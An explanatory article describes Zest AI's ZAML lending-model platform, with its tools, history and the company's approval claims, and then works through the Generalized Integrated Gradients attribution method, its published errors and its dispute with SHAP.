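# Zest AI's ZAML lending platform and the Generalized Integrated Gradients method

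## What ZAML was and why its models needed explaining

Zest Automated Machine Learning (ZAML) was software for credit underwriting, which means deciding who gets a loan and on what terms. ZestFinance, a Los Angeles company now called Zest AI, launched it on 14 February 2017. Lenders used ZAML to build machine-learning models that score applicants, and the company preferred models that combine several smaller ones. These combined models can predict well but are hard to explain, so a lender may see an applicant's score without knowing which facts about the applicant produced it. In September 2019, five of the company's researchers published Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG), a method for explaining such models that divides the difference between two applicants' scores among the model's inputs.

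Douglas Merrill, a former chief information officer of Google, founded ZestFinance in 2009 with other former Google employees. He thought the main weakness of US credit scoring was its mathematics. Conventional scores use logistic regression, a formula that weights each input, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Merrill told Future Nexus that the formula works well when all the data is present and correct, but fails unpredictably otherwise. He blamed missing and mistaken credit records for much of the trouble that 80 million Americans had getting credit. The company at first lent to subprime borrowers itself. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that it later left that business and concentrated on software for other lenders.

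### What the software did

At the launch, ZestFinance described tools that find, clean and merge records from thousands of sources. A lender could combine the usual credit bureau files with its own payment histories, purchase records and customer support data. It could also add less common signals, such as how an applicant filled out a form or moved around the lender's website. The tools were meant to help lenders assess people with little or no credit history. Baidu, the Chinese search company, worked with ZestFinance to turn search, location and payment data into credit scores.

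Next, the lender used modeling tools to train, combine and deploy models. Explainability tools then identified the most important inputs and flagged possible errors in a model.

US law requires a lender that refuses credit, or offers it on worse terms, to tell the applicant why in an adverse action notice. The lender also needs the reasons to check its own model. In testimony recorded in the Office of Rep. Sylvia Garcia's *Experts say artificial intelligence contributes to discrimination in lending* (2019), Merrill described a used-car lender whose model used a car's mileage and the borrower's state. These inputs seemed harmless, but together they predicted that a borrower was African-American.

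In 2017, ZAML consisted of tools for data, modeling and explanation. By August 2019 the tools had their own names. *Summer Internship Presentation* (Le, 2019), a set of slides by a ZestFinance intern, lists ZAML Explain, Monitor, Fair and Autodoc. Documentation matters because a lender must be able to show how it built a model. Jay Budzik, then the company's chief technology officer, wrote in *Many Heads Are Better Than One* (2019) that the documentation should let another practitioner reproduce the work, and that ZAML automated large parts of writing it.

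Monitoring is for detecting when applicants or the economy change afterwards and a model's predictions go stale. Common checks cover one input at a time, so they can miss an odd combination of ordinary values. ZAML Monitor used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild records and typically rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. Le tested a version tailored to one lending model on data from 970,000 customers of the Turkish bank Akbank and judged it better than a standard autoencoder. Mike de Vere, Merrill's successor as chief executive, told a House committee in *Prosperity, Fairness, and AI Work Hand-in-Hand* (2024) that the company locks its models before use, so even after a warning, a stale model stays as it is until someone rebuilds it.

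### From ZAML to Zest AI

ZestFinance brought ZAML to Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2018. In March 2019 it launched ZAML Fair, a tool for reducing bias in lending models (Future Nexus, *ZestFinance Launches ZAML Fair To Bring Fairness to Mortgage Lending*, 2019). According to Mortgage Professional America, the company estimated after trials with several mortgage lenders that the tool could remove 70% of the gap in mortgage approval rates between Hispanic and white borrowers, and over 40% of the gap between black and white borrowers.

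The company renamed itself Zest AI on 21 October 2019. It still called ZAML its flagship product that day, but the name later fell out of use, though it is unclear exactly when. Budzik's January 2020 article, *Introducing Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG)*, does not use the name, while an undated company page, *Redefining Explainable AI for Credit*, uses both "Zest AI" and "ZAML". Zest AI's 2026 product menu does not list ZAML.

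The business has grown. Its largest recent investment was $200 million from Insight Partners (Garfinkle, 2024). The company now sells underwriting models, fraud detection and LuLu, a generative AI product that gives lenders information on lending trends and policy. In April 2026, Zest AI (2026) reported more than 1,200 models in production, up from 600.

### What the company claimed for its models

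The most repeated figures are averages across clients. ZestFinance put the gain at 15% more approvals or 30% lower credit losses in *ZestFinance ports AI credit tool to Microsoft Cloud*, a company announcement that Finextra ran unedited. Zest AI explained in October 2019 that a typical client could either keep its risk constant and raise its approval rate by 15%, or keep its approval rate constant and cut losses by 30%. The 15% is most naturally read as a relative change, so a lender approving 40 of every 100 applicants would approve 46. Neither announcement gives the number of clients, the period or the models that ZAML replaced.

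Merrill gave figures by type of loan at a House hearing on 26 June 2019, which SIFMA's *House Financial Services Committee Task Force Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) summarizes. Banking Dive quoted Merrill as saying that approval rates had risen by 10% for credit cards, 15% for auto loans and 51% for personal loans, "each with no increase for defaults". The company now makes similar claims. Zest AI's *Smarter, Fairer, Efficient AI-Automated Credit Underwriting* advertises 25% more approvals without additional risk, or at least 20% less risk at constant approvals.

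Such claims are difficult to check, even for the lender. To find out whether a larger group of borrowers defaults no more often, it must either wait for the new loans to be repaid or default, or estimate the result from old records, which contain no repayment history for people it turned away. ZestFinance did not say which method it used for its averages. Its most striking case was Prestige Financial Services, an auto lender with $1.1 billion in assets, which doubled its lending within six months without added risk, according to Finextra's text. Six months is early to judge auto loans, which usually run for years.

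No one appears to have published an independent test of the approval and loss figures. De Vere told Congress that the research group FinRegLab and academics at Harvard Business School had analyzed the science behind the company's approach. But the research that FinRegLab (2022) released with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford concerns tools for explaining lending models and checking their fairness, not how many more people Zest's clients approve. The company also told Fortune (2020) that a federal bank regulator had audited a client's model and was satisfied with the reasons given for refusals, but that finding would not verify the loss figures.

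Outside research supports the broader idea that newer models can beat conventional credit scores. Albanesi and Vamossy (2021) compared their model with a credit score using AUC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one. Their model reached about 93% and the credit score about 82%, where guessing gives 50%. The model was not Zest's, so the result makes the company's claims more plausible but doesn't confirm its numbers.

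### Trees, networks and ensembles

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant has more than two late payments and then whether the applicant's debts exceed 40% of income. Each path through the questions ends in a number. The value at which an answer changes is called a split threshold. This tree's output stays the same as the debt ratio rises from 20% to 39%, then jumps just past 40%.

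A single small tree makes crude predictions, so modelers combine many. XGBoost, a widely used program, trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. The total has many more steps than a single tree's output, but it still changes only in jumps.

A neural network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple curve to each sum and passes the results to another layer that does the same. Training adjusts the weights until the final number fits past outcomes. The output has no steps, so it changes only slightly when an input changes slightly.

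An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. Lenders use ensembles because models that err in different ways cancel out some of one another's errors. Budzik gives the example of missing data. XGBoost has built-in handling for blank fields, while with a neural network the modeler has to decide what to put there. Either method can introduce errors, and blending the two kinds of model reduces the dependence on either method.

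The simplest ensemble averages its submodels' scores. In stacking, another model learns how much weight to give each score. ZestFinance preferred what it called deep stacking, in which this model is nonlinear and receives the applicant's original data along with the scores. It can then rely on different submodels for different income bands.

The company's own example predicts defaults on auto loans. The data covered more than 100,000 borrowers and 1,100 input variables, and Le identifies the lender as Prestige. Budzik's team trained four XGBoost models and two neural networks on variables from different sets of credit bureau data. A further neural network takes their six scores, together with the original inputs, and produces the final score. Budzik reported these results on validation data, with savings estimated against a logistic regression model:

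| Model | AUC | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of all six | 0.803 | $21 million |
| XGBoost 1 | 0.791 | $18 million |
| XGBoost 2 | 0.791 | $18 million |
| XGBoost 3 | 0.781 | $17 million |
| XGBoost 4 | 0.782 | $17 million |
| Neural network 1 | 0.750 | $16 million |
| Neural network 2 | 0.786 | $18 million |

The ensemble's AUC was 0.012 higher than the best single model's, which means it correctly ordered about 12 more pairs of borrowers in every thousand. AUC is a proportion, so Budzik was wrong to argue that the gain is larger than it looks because AUC is on a logarithmic scale like the Richter scale. The dollar estimate is a better argument, since $3 million a year is a meaningful amount for a $500 million loan business. Over six months, the ensemble's daily AUC also varied 21% less than the best XGBoost model's, but only 3% less than the best neural network's.

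Still, a single XGBoost model already delivered about $18 million of the $21 million, and tools for explaining tree models existed before GIG. A new method was needed largely for the remaining $3 million or so. Integrated Gradients, the method that GIG extends, uses the slope of a model's output, but a tree model's slope is zero between thresholds and undefined at them. TreeExplainer, a fast tool in the SHAP package, works only on trees. Neither tool can explain a neural network that takes the scores of tree models as inputs.

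### From raw outputs to ranks

There is one more step between the model and the decision. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, distinguish margin space, the model's raw output, from score space, the same output after conversion to the scale on which someone decides. (The first author is John Merrill; Douglas Merrill is the last of the five.)

A raw output of 1.3 means little by itself. A lender that wants to approve 60% of its applications needs to know where each one stands among all the others, so it converts raw outputs to ranks. A lender that aims for the best return would convert them to expected payoffs instead. The conversion to ranks uses the empirical cumulative distribution function, or ECDF:

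F(z) = (number of outputs at or below z) / (total number of outputs)

Suppose higher outputs mean safer applicants. If 700 of 1,000 outputs are at or below 1.3, then F(1.3) = 0.70, and an applicant with that output is in the safest 60%.

An ECDF is itself a step function, with a step at every observed output. Merrill and colleagues therefore replace it with connected straight lines that stay close to the steps. This smoothed ECDF has a slope almost everywhere and is quick to compute.

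When raw outputs are converted to ranks, the same change in output can move applicants by very different amounts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs lie between 0.0 and 0.2, and only five lie between 3.0 and 3.2. If one more late payment lowers an applicant's output by 0.2, the applicant's rank falls by about 20 percentage points if the output drops from 0.2 to 0.0, but by only half a point if it drops from 3.2 to 3.0. A lender that has divided the raw output among the inputs therefore still has to explain the rank it used to make its decision.

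This affects even a model made only of trees. Merrill and colleagues argue that TreeExplainer can convert its explanations to score space only by assuming that the inputs are statistically independent. Credit data rarely meet that assumption. For example, a model may include both an applicant's credit score and the late payments used to calculate it.

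## How to compute a GIG explanation

A GIG explanation is a feature attribution that divides the difference between two scores among a model's inputs. Where the score changes smoothly, GIG uses Integrated Gradients (IG). Where the score jumps, GIG attributes the jump to the input that caused it. If several inputs cause a jump together, GIG divides it among them using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.

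One small model is enough to compare these methods. It has two inputs, x and y, and its score is

f(x, y) = (T(x) + y)²

T is a decision tree with a single split. It outputs 0 when x is below 0.25 and 1 otherwise. The squaring represents the neural network at the top of an ensemble, which receives both a tree's output and an original input. Suppose the applicant has x = 1 and y = 1, and the lender compares the applicant with a reference point that has x = 0 and y = 0. The applicant scores 4 and the reference point scores 0, so the explanation must divide 4 points between x and y.

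### Shapley values

The Shapley value divides a group's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the earnings rise at that moment. Since this amount can depend on who joined earlier, the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. For member i of a group of n,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of members that leaves out i. |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is what they earn on their own. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

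With a model, the inputs are the members and the score is the earnings. But a model needs a value for every input, so the user has to choose a rule for what the model outputs when only some inputs count as present. Merrill and colleagues call this rule a lift. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) analyzes a simple lift called Baseline Shapley, in which each absent input takes its value from the reference point.

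In the example, the score is 0 with neither input present, 1 with only x, 1 with only y, and 4 with both. If x is added first, it raises the score by 1 and y then raises it by 3. If y is added first, the amounts are reversed. Each input is therefore credited with 2, the average of 1 and 3.

This is easy with two inputs, but the number of sets doubles with each added input. A lending model with 1,100 inputs has far too many sets to try one by one.

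### Integrated Gradients and the trouble with trees

IG moves all the inputs together, in a straight line from the reference point s to the applicant e. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution to input i as

IGᵢ = (eᵢ − sᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope taken at s + α(e − s)

Here α is the fraction of the line covered so far, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the score when only input i changes. The integral averages that slope along the line, and IG multiplies the average by the total change in input i.

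Suppose the score is f = sin(x + y) and the inputs move along a straight line from (0.5, 1) to (7, 3). The sum x + y goes from 1.5 to 10, and the score goes from 0.997 to −0.544, a change of −1.54. At every point, the score's slope is the same with respect to x and y, and its average along the line is −1.54 / 8.5, or about −0.181. Multiplying this average by the change in each input, 6.5 for x and 2 for y, gives x about −1.18 and y about −0.36.

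Software usually approximates the integral by averaging slopes at many points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, and using more points if they don't.

IG and Baseline Shapley can disagree even on smooth models. For the function (x + y)³, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi calculate attributions of 180 to x and 36 to y with IG, but 170 and 46 with Baseline Shapley.

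IG misses the jumps in a tree's output because it uses only slopes. The output of T rises from 0 to 1 along the line, but IG applied to T alone assigns 0 to x. In the full example, IG assigns 0 to x and 2.5 to y, which leaves out 1.5 of the 4 points, the size of the jump.

This restriction is easy to miss because it appears in a footnote. Sundararajan and colleagues state that the attributions add up whenever a function is "differentiable almost everywhere", and the footnote adds that the function must also be continuous everywhere. A tree meets the first condition but not the second.

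Using more points doesn't reliably help either. Hentschel (2026), in *TreeIG*, estimated slopes on trees by nudging the inputs slightly. The estimated slope is zero if the nudge crosses no threshold and enormous if it crosses one. For a tree with one input, five thresholds and a true change of 1, the estimate was 0 with 5 points, 1.155 with both 20 and 100, and 1.008 with 1,000. For a boosted-tree model of house prices with 292 inputs, even with 1,000 points the total was off by a median of 86% of the true change.

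### The procedure

GIG calculates the jumps separately. In the form that adds up correctly, the attribution to input i is

GIGᵢ = (eᵢ − sᵢ) × Σ ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα + Σ Jᵢ

The first sum runs over the smooth stretches between jumps, with the integral taken over each stretch. The second runs over the points where the line meets a threshold, and Jᵢ is the part of the jump there that goes to input i. The steps are:

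1. Choose the two cases, s and e. Use as f the score on which the lender actually decides, including any conversion of the raw output.
2. Collect the split thresholds from all the trees. A threshold b on input i lies on the line if b is between sᵢ and eᵢ, and the line crosses it at α = (b − sᵢ) / (eᵢ − sᵢ). Sort the crossings by α.
3. On each stretch between crossings, hold the tree outputs fixed and apply IG.
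4. At each crossing, subtract the score just before it from the score just after it. If the threshold belongs to one input, that input gets the whole difference.
5. If the line crosses thresholds on several inputs at the same point, divide the jump by the corner rule below.
6. Add up each input's amounts and check that the total equals f(e) − f(s).

*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020), a later paper from Zest AI, describes searching each tree recursively for crossings and then merging the results. If two trees split the same input at the same value, the two splits count as one threshold.

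Step 4 requires exact scores on both sides of a crossing. Merrill and colleagues get them by treating the model as a smooth function of the inputs and the tree outputs. For the score just before a crossing, they evaluate this function using the input values at the crossing and the tree outputs from the middle of the preceding stretch, where those outputs are constant. For the score just after, they use the same input values with the tree outputs from the middle of the next stretch.

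In the example, x and y both equal α along the line, and the only crossing is at α = 0.25. GIG divides the 4 points like this:

| Part of the line | Score before | Score after | To x | To y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Jump at 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1.5625 | 1.5 | 0 |
| From 0.25 to 1 | 1.5625 | 4 | 0 | 2.4375 |
| Total | | | 1.5 | 2.5 |

On the smooth stretches, y gets all the credit for the change in score because T is constant there. At the crossing, y is 0.25, so the score jumps from (0 + 0.25)² to (1 + 0.25)², and x gets the difference of 1.5.

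Baseline Shapley gave 2 to both x and y. GIG's result differs because it depends on the position of the threshold, which Baseline Shapley ignores. If T switched at 0.75 instead, the jump would be 1.75² − 0.75² = 2.5, and GIG would give 2.5 to x and 1.5 to y. The scores of the applicant and the reference point would not change, and Baseline Shapley would still give 2 to each variable.

A lender that decides by rank includes the smoothed ECDF in f, so each jump is a difference between two ranks. Hentschel applies the same principle to models made only of trees, taking any function of the output and subtracting its value before each jump from its value after.

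### When several thresholds meet

Sometimes the line crosses thresholds on several inputs at the same point. The thresholds meet there in a corner and divide the space around it into cells. With two inputs, x and y, there are four cells: one where neither input has crossed its threshold, one where only x has, one where only y has, and one where both have. The line passes directly from the first cell to the last, but GIG uses the scores in all four.

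If k inputs cross together, input i gets

Jᵢ = Σ [ j! (k − j − 1)! / k! ] × [ f(S and i crossed) − f(S crossed) ]

This is the Shapley formula applied to the corner. S is any set of the other inputs at the corner, j is the number of inputs in S, and the scores are taken in the neighboring cells, right next to the corner. With two inputs, both weights are 1/2. With three, the weight is 1/3 when none or both of the others have crossed, and 1/6 in each of the two cases where only one has.

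Suppose the score is 0 before the corner, 0.2 if only x has crossed, 0.4 if only y has crossed, and 1.0 after both have:

- x gets ½ × (0.2 − 0) + ½ × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.4
- y gets ½ × (0.4 − 0) + ½ × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.6

The score in the cell where only x has crossed its threshold comes from the tree outputs at a point with x slightly past that threshold and y slightly short of its own. These steps must be small enough not to reach another threshold, so Merrill and colleagues list every threshold the line meets, including those where the score on the line doesn't jump.

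Hentschel argues there is no canonical way to divide such a jump but considers averaging over the orders of crossing more principled than giving the whole jump to one input or splitting it equally. In the example, an equal split would give 0.5 to each.

If a model codes a yes-or-no input as 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", any threshold between them gives the same answer for every real applicant, as Hentschel points out, but the exact threshold can change a GIG explanation. For example, a tree might output 1 only if the applicant has both a past bankruptcy and a recent late payment. With both thresholds at 0.5, GIG attributes half of the jump in output to each input. With thresholds of 0.4 for bankruptcy and 0.6 for late payment, the output changes only at the late-payment threshold, so GIG attributes the whole jump to late payment. Treating all yes-or-no thresholds as 0.5 avoids this arbitrary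 difference. A tree model with only yes-or-no inputs then has the same attributions under GIG as under Baseline Shapley.

### A case that lies exactly on a threshold

The applicant or the reference point may lie on a threshold. This can easily happen when an input is a whole number, such as a count of late payments, and its thresholds are whole numbers too.

With a single threshold, any difference between the case's actual score and the score right next to it on the line goes to the input that has the threshold. In the example, T counts 0.25 as past the threshold, so a line includes the jump if it rises to x = 0.25 and ends there, or if it starts at 0.25 and falls, in which case the jump comes immediately. A line that starts at 0.25 and rises does not include it. An input with the same value in both cases gets nothing, even if that value is a threshold.

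At a corner, each of the k inputs gets an equal share of the difference between the case's own score and the neighboring score on the line, plus half of the adjustment that the cells off the line would make if the line passed straight through. In the four-cell example, the full rule gives x 0.4 and y 0.6 rather than 0.5 each, so the adjustment is −0.1 for x and +0.1 for y. If the applicant lies exactly on the corner and has a score of 1.0, a line that ends there gives x 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 and y 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55.

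A line that starts at the same corner and continues upward attributes −0.05 to x and +0.05 to y, although the score doesn't jump. These amounts make the attributions from the two halves of a longer line add up to 0.4 and 0.6. Merrill and colleagues chose the factor of one half so that swapping the two cases reverses the sign of every attribution and changes nothing else.

### Errors in the published accounts

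Anyone who programs GIG from the published texts should correct several slips first.

| Source | As published | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues, definition for comparing two cases | Attributions add up to f(s) − f(e) | f(e) − f(s) |
| Merrill and colleagues, sin(x + y) example | −0.8 and −0.27 | About −1.18 and −0.36 |
| Merrill and colleagues, corner weights | One positive weight per cell | Minus sign for inputs that haven't crossed |
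| Merrill and colleagues, algorithm | Smooth part without the factor (e − s) | Multiply by eᵢ − sᵢ |
| Budzik | Attribution at a jump is the average of the two sides | Difference between the two sides |

The reversed sign in the definition is the most dangerous error for a lender, because it would make an input that lowered an applicant's score appear to have raised it. The paper's IG formula has the correct sign.

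The other errors in the table show up when the attributions are added. The published figures for sin(x + y) total −1.07, while the score changes by −1.54. Without the factor (e − s), the algorithm would give x and y about −0.18 each. With only positive weights, the corner example would give 0.8 to each input, although the whole jump is 1.0. In the main example, the average of the two sides is 0.8125 instead of 1.5, which would make the total 3.3125 instead of 4.

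The algorithm also makes errors at the ends of the line. Its formulas for a case on a threshold give values that don't add up to the change in score, and it skips the jump if the second case lies on exactly one threshold. The algorithm in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* also needs correcting because it swaps the two ends of the line and continues one branch of its search from the wrong node.

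### Which models GIG covers and what it costs

GIG covers models whose score jumps only at thresholds on single inputs. These include ordinary decision trees, neural networks and smooth combinations of the two. They don't include a tree that splits on a weighted sum of inputs, such as 2x + y > 3, because its boundary is slanted. Merrill and colleagues suggest dividing a jump at a slanted or curved boundary according to the boundary's direction at the crossing, but their proof doesn't cover these boundaries.

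This also limits how a lender can build an ensemble. If a tree model splits on a neural network's score, the boundary is usually curved in the original inputs, so GIG does not cover the ensemble. The same applies to a final cutoff that turns a neural network's score into "approve" or "refuse". An ordinary ECDF would cause the same problem, but the smoothed version avoids it.

GIG also inherits a weakness of IG. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that neural networks with common building blocks, such as the maximum of two numbers, may not have a slope everywhere. The line usually meets these kinks only at isolated points, which don't affect the result. But if the function is the larger of x and y, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink, so the formula gives no answer.

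The amount of computation in one comparison depends mostly on the number of crossings. Each ordinary crossing requires evaluating the score twice, and each smooth stretch requires calculating the slopes at least once. In one of Hentschel's simulations, with two inputs and 200 trees of depth 4, the line had 140 crossings on average. Comparing an applicant with many reference points multiplies the computation by the number of points.

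Corners take more computation because k inputs that cross thresholds together create 2ᵏ cells, which is 4 for two inputs, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Merrill and colleagues report that in their studies, typically no more than a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one threshold. Lines between applicants who differ on many yes-or-no inputs could produce much larger corners. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* uses sampling for these.

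Models made only of trees have no smooth stretches to integrate. Hentschel's open-source TreeIG package handles this case for scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM models. On the house-price model, it took about a quarter as long as TreeSHAP, the algorithm behind SHAP's TreeExplainer. The package does not cover an ensemble that feeds tree scores into a neural network, so a lender with such a model still has to calculate both the smooth stretches and the jumps.

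## Whether the claims for GIG hold

Merrill and colleagues say they prove that GIG is "the only correct method" for models that mix smooth parts with jumps, given a small set of axioms that every acceptable attribution must meet. The axioms as printed contradict one another, and after the obvious correction they still allow other methods. GIG is still a reasonable choice, but its published tests don't show that it is more accurate than the alternatives.

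### The axioms

| Axiom | Requirement | Effect on GIG |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The attributions add up to the difference between the two scores | GIG must hand out the whole of every jump |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions | GIG can break a complicated corner into simple steps |
| Null inputs | An input that never affects the score gets nothing | A jump at one input's threshold goes to that input |
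| Symmetry | Two inputs that the model treats interchangeably get equal amounts | Inputs that cause a jump only together share it equally |
| Strong symmetry | Exchanging two inputs' roles in the model exchanges their attributions | Where a case lies on a corner, the order of the inputs doesn't matter |
| Remote changes | Scores away from the line between the two cases have no effect | GIG can treat each crossing separately |
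| Constant inputs | An input with the same value in both cases gets nothing | Only inputs that differ can get credit |
| Reflexivity | Swapping the two cases reverses every sign | The adjustment at an end of the line gets a factor of one half |

The corner weights follow from the first four. Suppose a score rises by 1 only after both x and y have crossed their thresholds. By symmetry, each input gets 0.5. If the score instead rises by 1 as soon as either input crosses its threshold, the model equals a step in x plus a step in y minus the model that needs both, so by linearity each input gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Every corner is a weighted sum of steps like these, so the same method gives the Shapley weights.

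### Gaps in the uniqueness proof

As printed, the symmetry axiom conflicts with the other axioms, so no method, including GIG, can satisfy them all. If x rises by 1 and y by 3 in the model x + y, the other axioms require attributions of 1 and 3. But symmetry requires equal attributions, because the model treats x and y interchangeably. The paper's own example, sin(x + y), leads to the same conflict, and strong symmetry has the same flaw.

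In their work on IG, Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the problem by applying symmetry only when the two inputs also have equal values in both cases. With that correction the axioms are consistent, but more than one method satisfies them.

One gap is that the GIG theorem only settles what to do at jumps. For the smooth parts, Merrill and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that IG is the only method that adds up slopes along a path. But a curved path can also meet the corrected axioms. For example, each input could run slightly ahead of the straight line in the first half of the path and equally far behind it in the second, by an amount that depends on how much the input changes overall. Inputs with equal values in both cases would still move together, and swapping the cases would retrace the same curve.

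Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, studied whether symmetry singles out the straight-line path. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, found that the uniqueness claims for IG relied on theorems about a different class of functions from neural networks. They restored the claims by adding an axiom that no input may get a negative attribution if the score can never fall as the inputs move toward the applicant's values. The GIG paper does not include this axiom.

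The other gap is in how GIG handles corners. In the earlier corner example, x accounts for 0.2 of the jump on its own and y for 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 appears only when both cross. GIG splits that 0.4 equally between them, so x gets 0.4 and y gets 0.6.

Another rule splits the remainder according to how the inputs move. If both rise, it splits the remainder in proportion to how far each moves, and if both fall, in inverse proportion. If one rises and the other falls, the rising input gets all of it. When x rises by 3 and y by 1, each ends up with 0.5. This rule also meets the corrected axioms, including the reversal of signs, and a similar adjustment works for larger corners.

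An extra axiom would close both gaps for methods that follow a single path. It would require that attributions not depend on the scale used for an input, so it wouldn't matter whether a lender records income in dollars or thousands of dollars, or counts payments missed or payments made. Anyone could then rescale the inputs so that each one that differs runs from 0 to 1, and symmetry would require a straight line and GIG's corner rule. Without this axiom, Hentschel is right that simultaneous crossings have "no canonical allocation rule", although the GIG theorem implies that they have one.

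### The argument about lifts

Merrill and colleagues also argue that Shapley values are subjective because they depend on an arbitrary lift, the rule for what a model outputs when some inputs are absent. They illustrate this with artificial lifts. One outputs the full score only when every input is present, and another outputs it when any input is present. Under both, every input gets an equal share of the score, even an input the model ignores. A third lift gives unequal shares, but the published formula for those shares is wrong. For a score of 10 and two inputs, the formula gives 4.5 and 4, which leaves 1.5 unassigned. The correct shares are 4.5 and 5.5.

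Shapley's theorem does give a unique answer only after someone has chosen a lift, as Sundararajan and Najmi also pointed out. But they gave axioms that single out Baseline Shapley, so two different methods can each be "the only correct" one, depending on the axioms.

The axiom on remote changes is the one that excludes Baseline Shapley, which scores mixtures, such as a case with the applicant's x and the reference point's y. The line between the applicant and the reference point usually does not pass near these mixtures. A user who cares about them has no reason to accept the axiom.

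If raising an input never lowers the score, then raising it never reduces its attribution under Baseline Shapley, but it can under GIG. In the earlier example, with the score (T(x) + y)², GIG gave x 1.5 of the 4 points when the applicant had x = 1. If the applicant has x = 2.5 instead, the score is still 4, but the line crosses the threshold when y is only 0.1, so x gets 1.1² − 0.1² = 1.2. Baseline Shapley gives x 2 points in both cases. If x counted late payments and the score measured risk, GIG would attribute less of the risk to late payments for the applicant who had more of them.

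GIG also involves a choice of its own, the straight-line path. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that IG's attributions vary with the path, and say that computing GIG along an arbitrary path isn't feasible in general. The straight line is therefore a practical choice, but using it is hard to reconcile with their statement that GIG has no arbitrary choices.

### What no additive method can reveal

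GIG is linear, and its attributions add up to the change in score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, attributions from methods with these two properties can be no better than random guessing for predicting how the model would respond to a changed input. This problem is more basic than any flaw in GIG's uniqueness proof, and would remain even if that proof were correct.

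To see why, suppose two models score risk from the debt ratio alone. Both give 0 at the reference point's ratio of 20% and 10 at the applicant's ratio of 45%. Between them, the score rises throughout in the first model, but in the second it peaks at 35% and then falls to 10. Every additive method attributes 10 points to the debt ratio in both models, yet paying off a little debt would lower the applicant's risk score in the first and raise it in the second. To learn which would happen, the lender has to change the debt ratio and run the model again.

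Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues criticize Shapley-based explanations on similar practical grounds. They argue that Shapley values aren't naturally suited to what people want from an explanation, and that fixing their mathematical problems adds further complexity, such as the need for causal reasoning.

### The dispute with SHAP

Besides the lift, ZestFinance made two main arguments against SHAP in 2019. It said that SHAP's tools assumed statistically independent inputs, and that they couldn't otherwise explain a converted score such as a rank. Budzik wrote that they required either independence or the replacement of missing values with an average, and called both "non-starters" in financial services. The company also took the argument to Congress. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the record of the June 2019 hearing, lists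 on page 170 a ZestFinance article titled "Clarifying Why SHAP Shouldn't Be Used Alone", which Representative French Hill submitted.

Two of SHAP's creators, Lundberg and Lee, later gave what amounts to an answer in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022), which distinguishes two lifts. An observational lift averages the model's output over people who resemble the applicant on the inputs that count as present. An interventional lift keeps those inputs fixed and fills in the others from reference cases, whether or not the combination is realistic. In the original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee aimed for the observational lift but in practice calculated the interventional one.

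The two lifts agree if the inputs are independent, which is where the independence assumption came from. A user who wants the interventional lift doesn't need that assumption, and the result is then the average of Baseline Shapley over the reference cases. Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional lift because the observational one can credit an input the model never uses if it is correlated with one the model does use.

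The drawback is that the model has to score unrealistic people, such as one with the applicant's excellent credit score and someone else's late payments. GIG mostly avoids such mismatches because it moves all the inputs together, although its corner rule uses some mismatches on a small scale. Its line also passes through impossible cases, such as an applicant with half a bankruptcy.

The objection about converted scores is also weaker now. TreeExplainer, in the SHAP package, can now explain a probability instead of a raw output if the user supplies reference cases. KernelExplainer, a slower tool in the same package, accepts any scoring function, including one that ends in a smoothed ECDF. It estimates the attributions by sampling, so they vary somewhat from run to run.

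Zest AI's own tone also changed. An opinion piece for the company in American Banker called Shapley's methods "perfect" for explaining how machine-learning models work.

### G-DeepSHAP, a rival for mixed models

Chen and colleagues also introduced Generalized DeepSHAP (G-DeepSHAP), which explains chains of tree models, neural networks and linear models. It starts with the final model and divides the change in that model's output among its inputs. If one of those inputs is another model's score, G-DeepSHAP divides that input's share among the earlier model's inputs, in proportion to their attributions for the earlier score. It repeats this for many reference cases and averages the results.

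G-DeepSHAP is fast but approximate. For the earlier function (x + y)³, it divides the change of 216 in the ratio 5 to 1, giving 180 and 36. These values match IG rather than Baseline Shapley, which G-DeepSHAP is meant to approximate.

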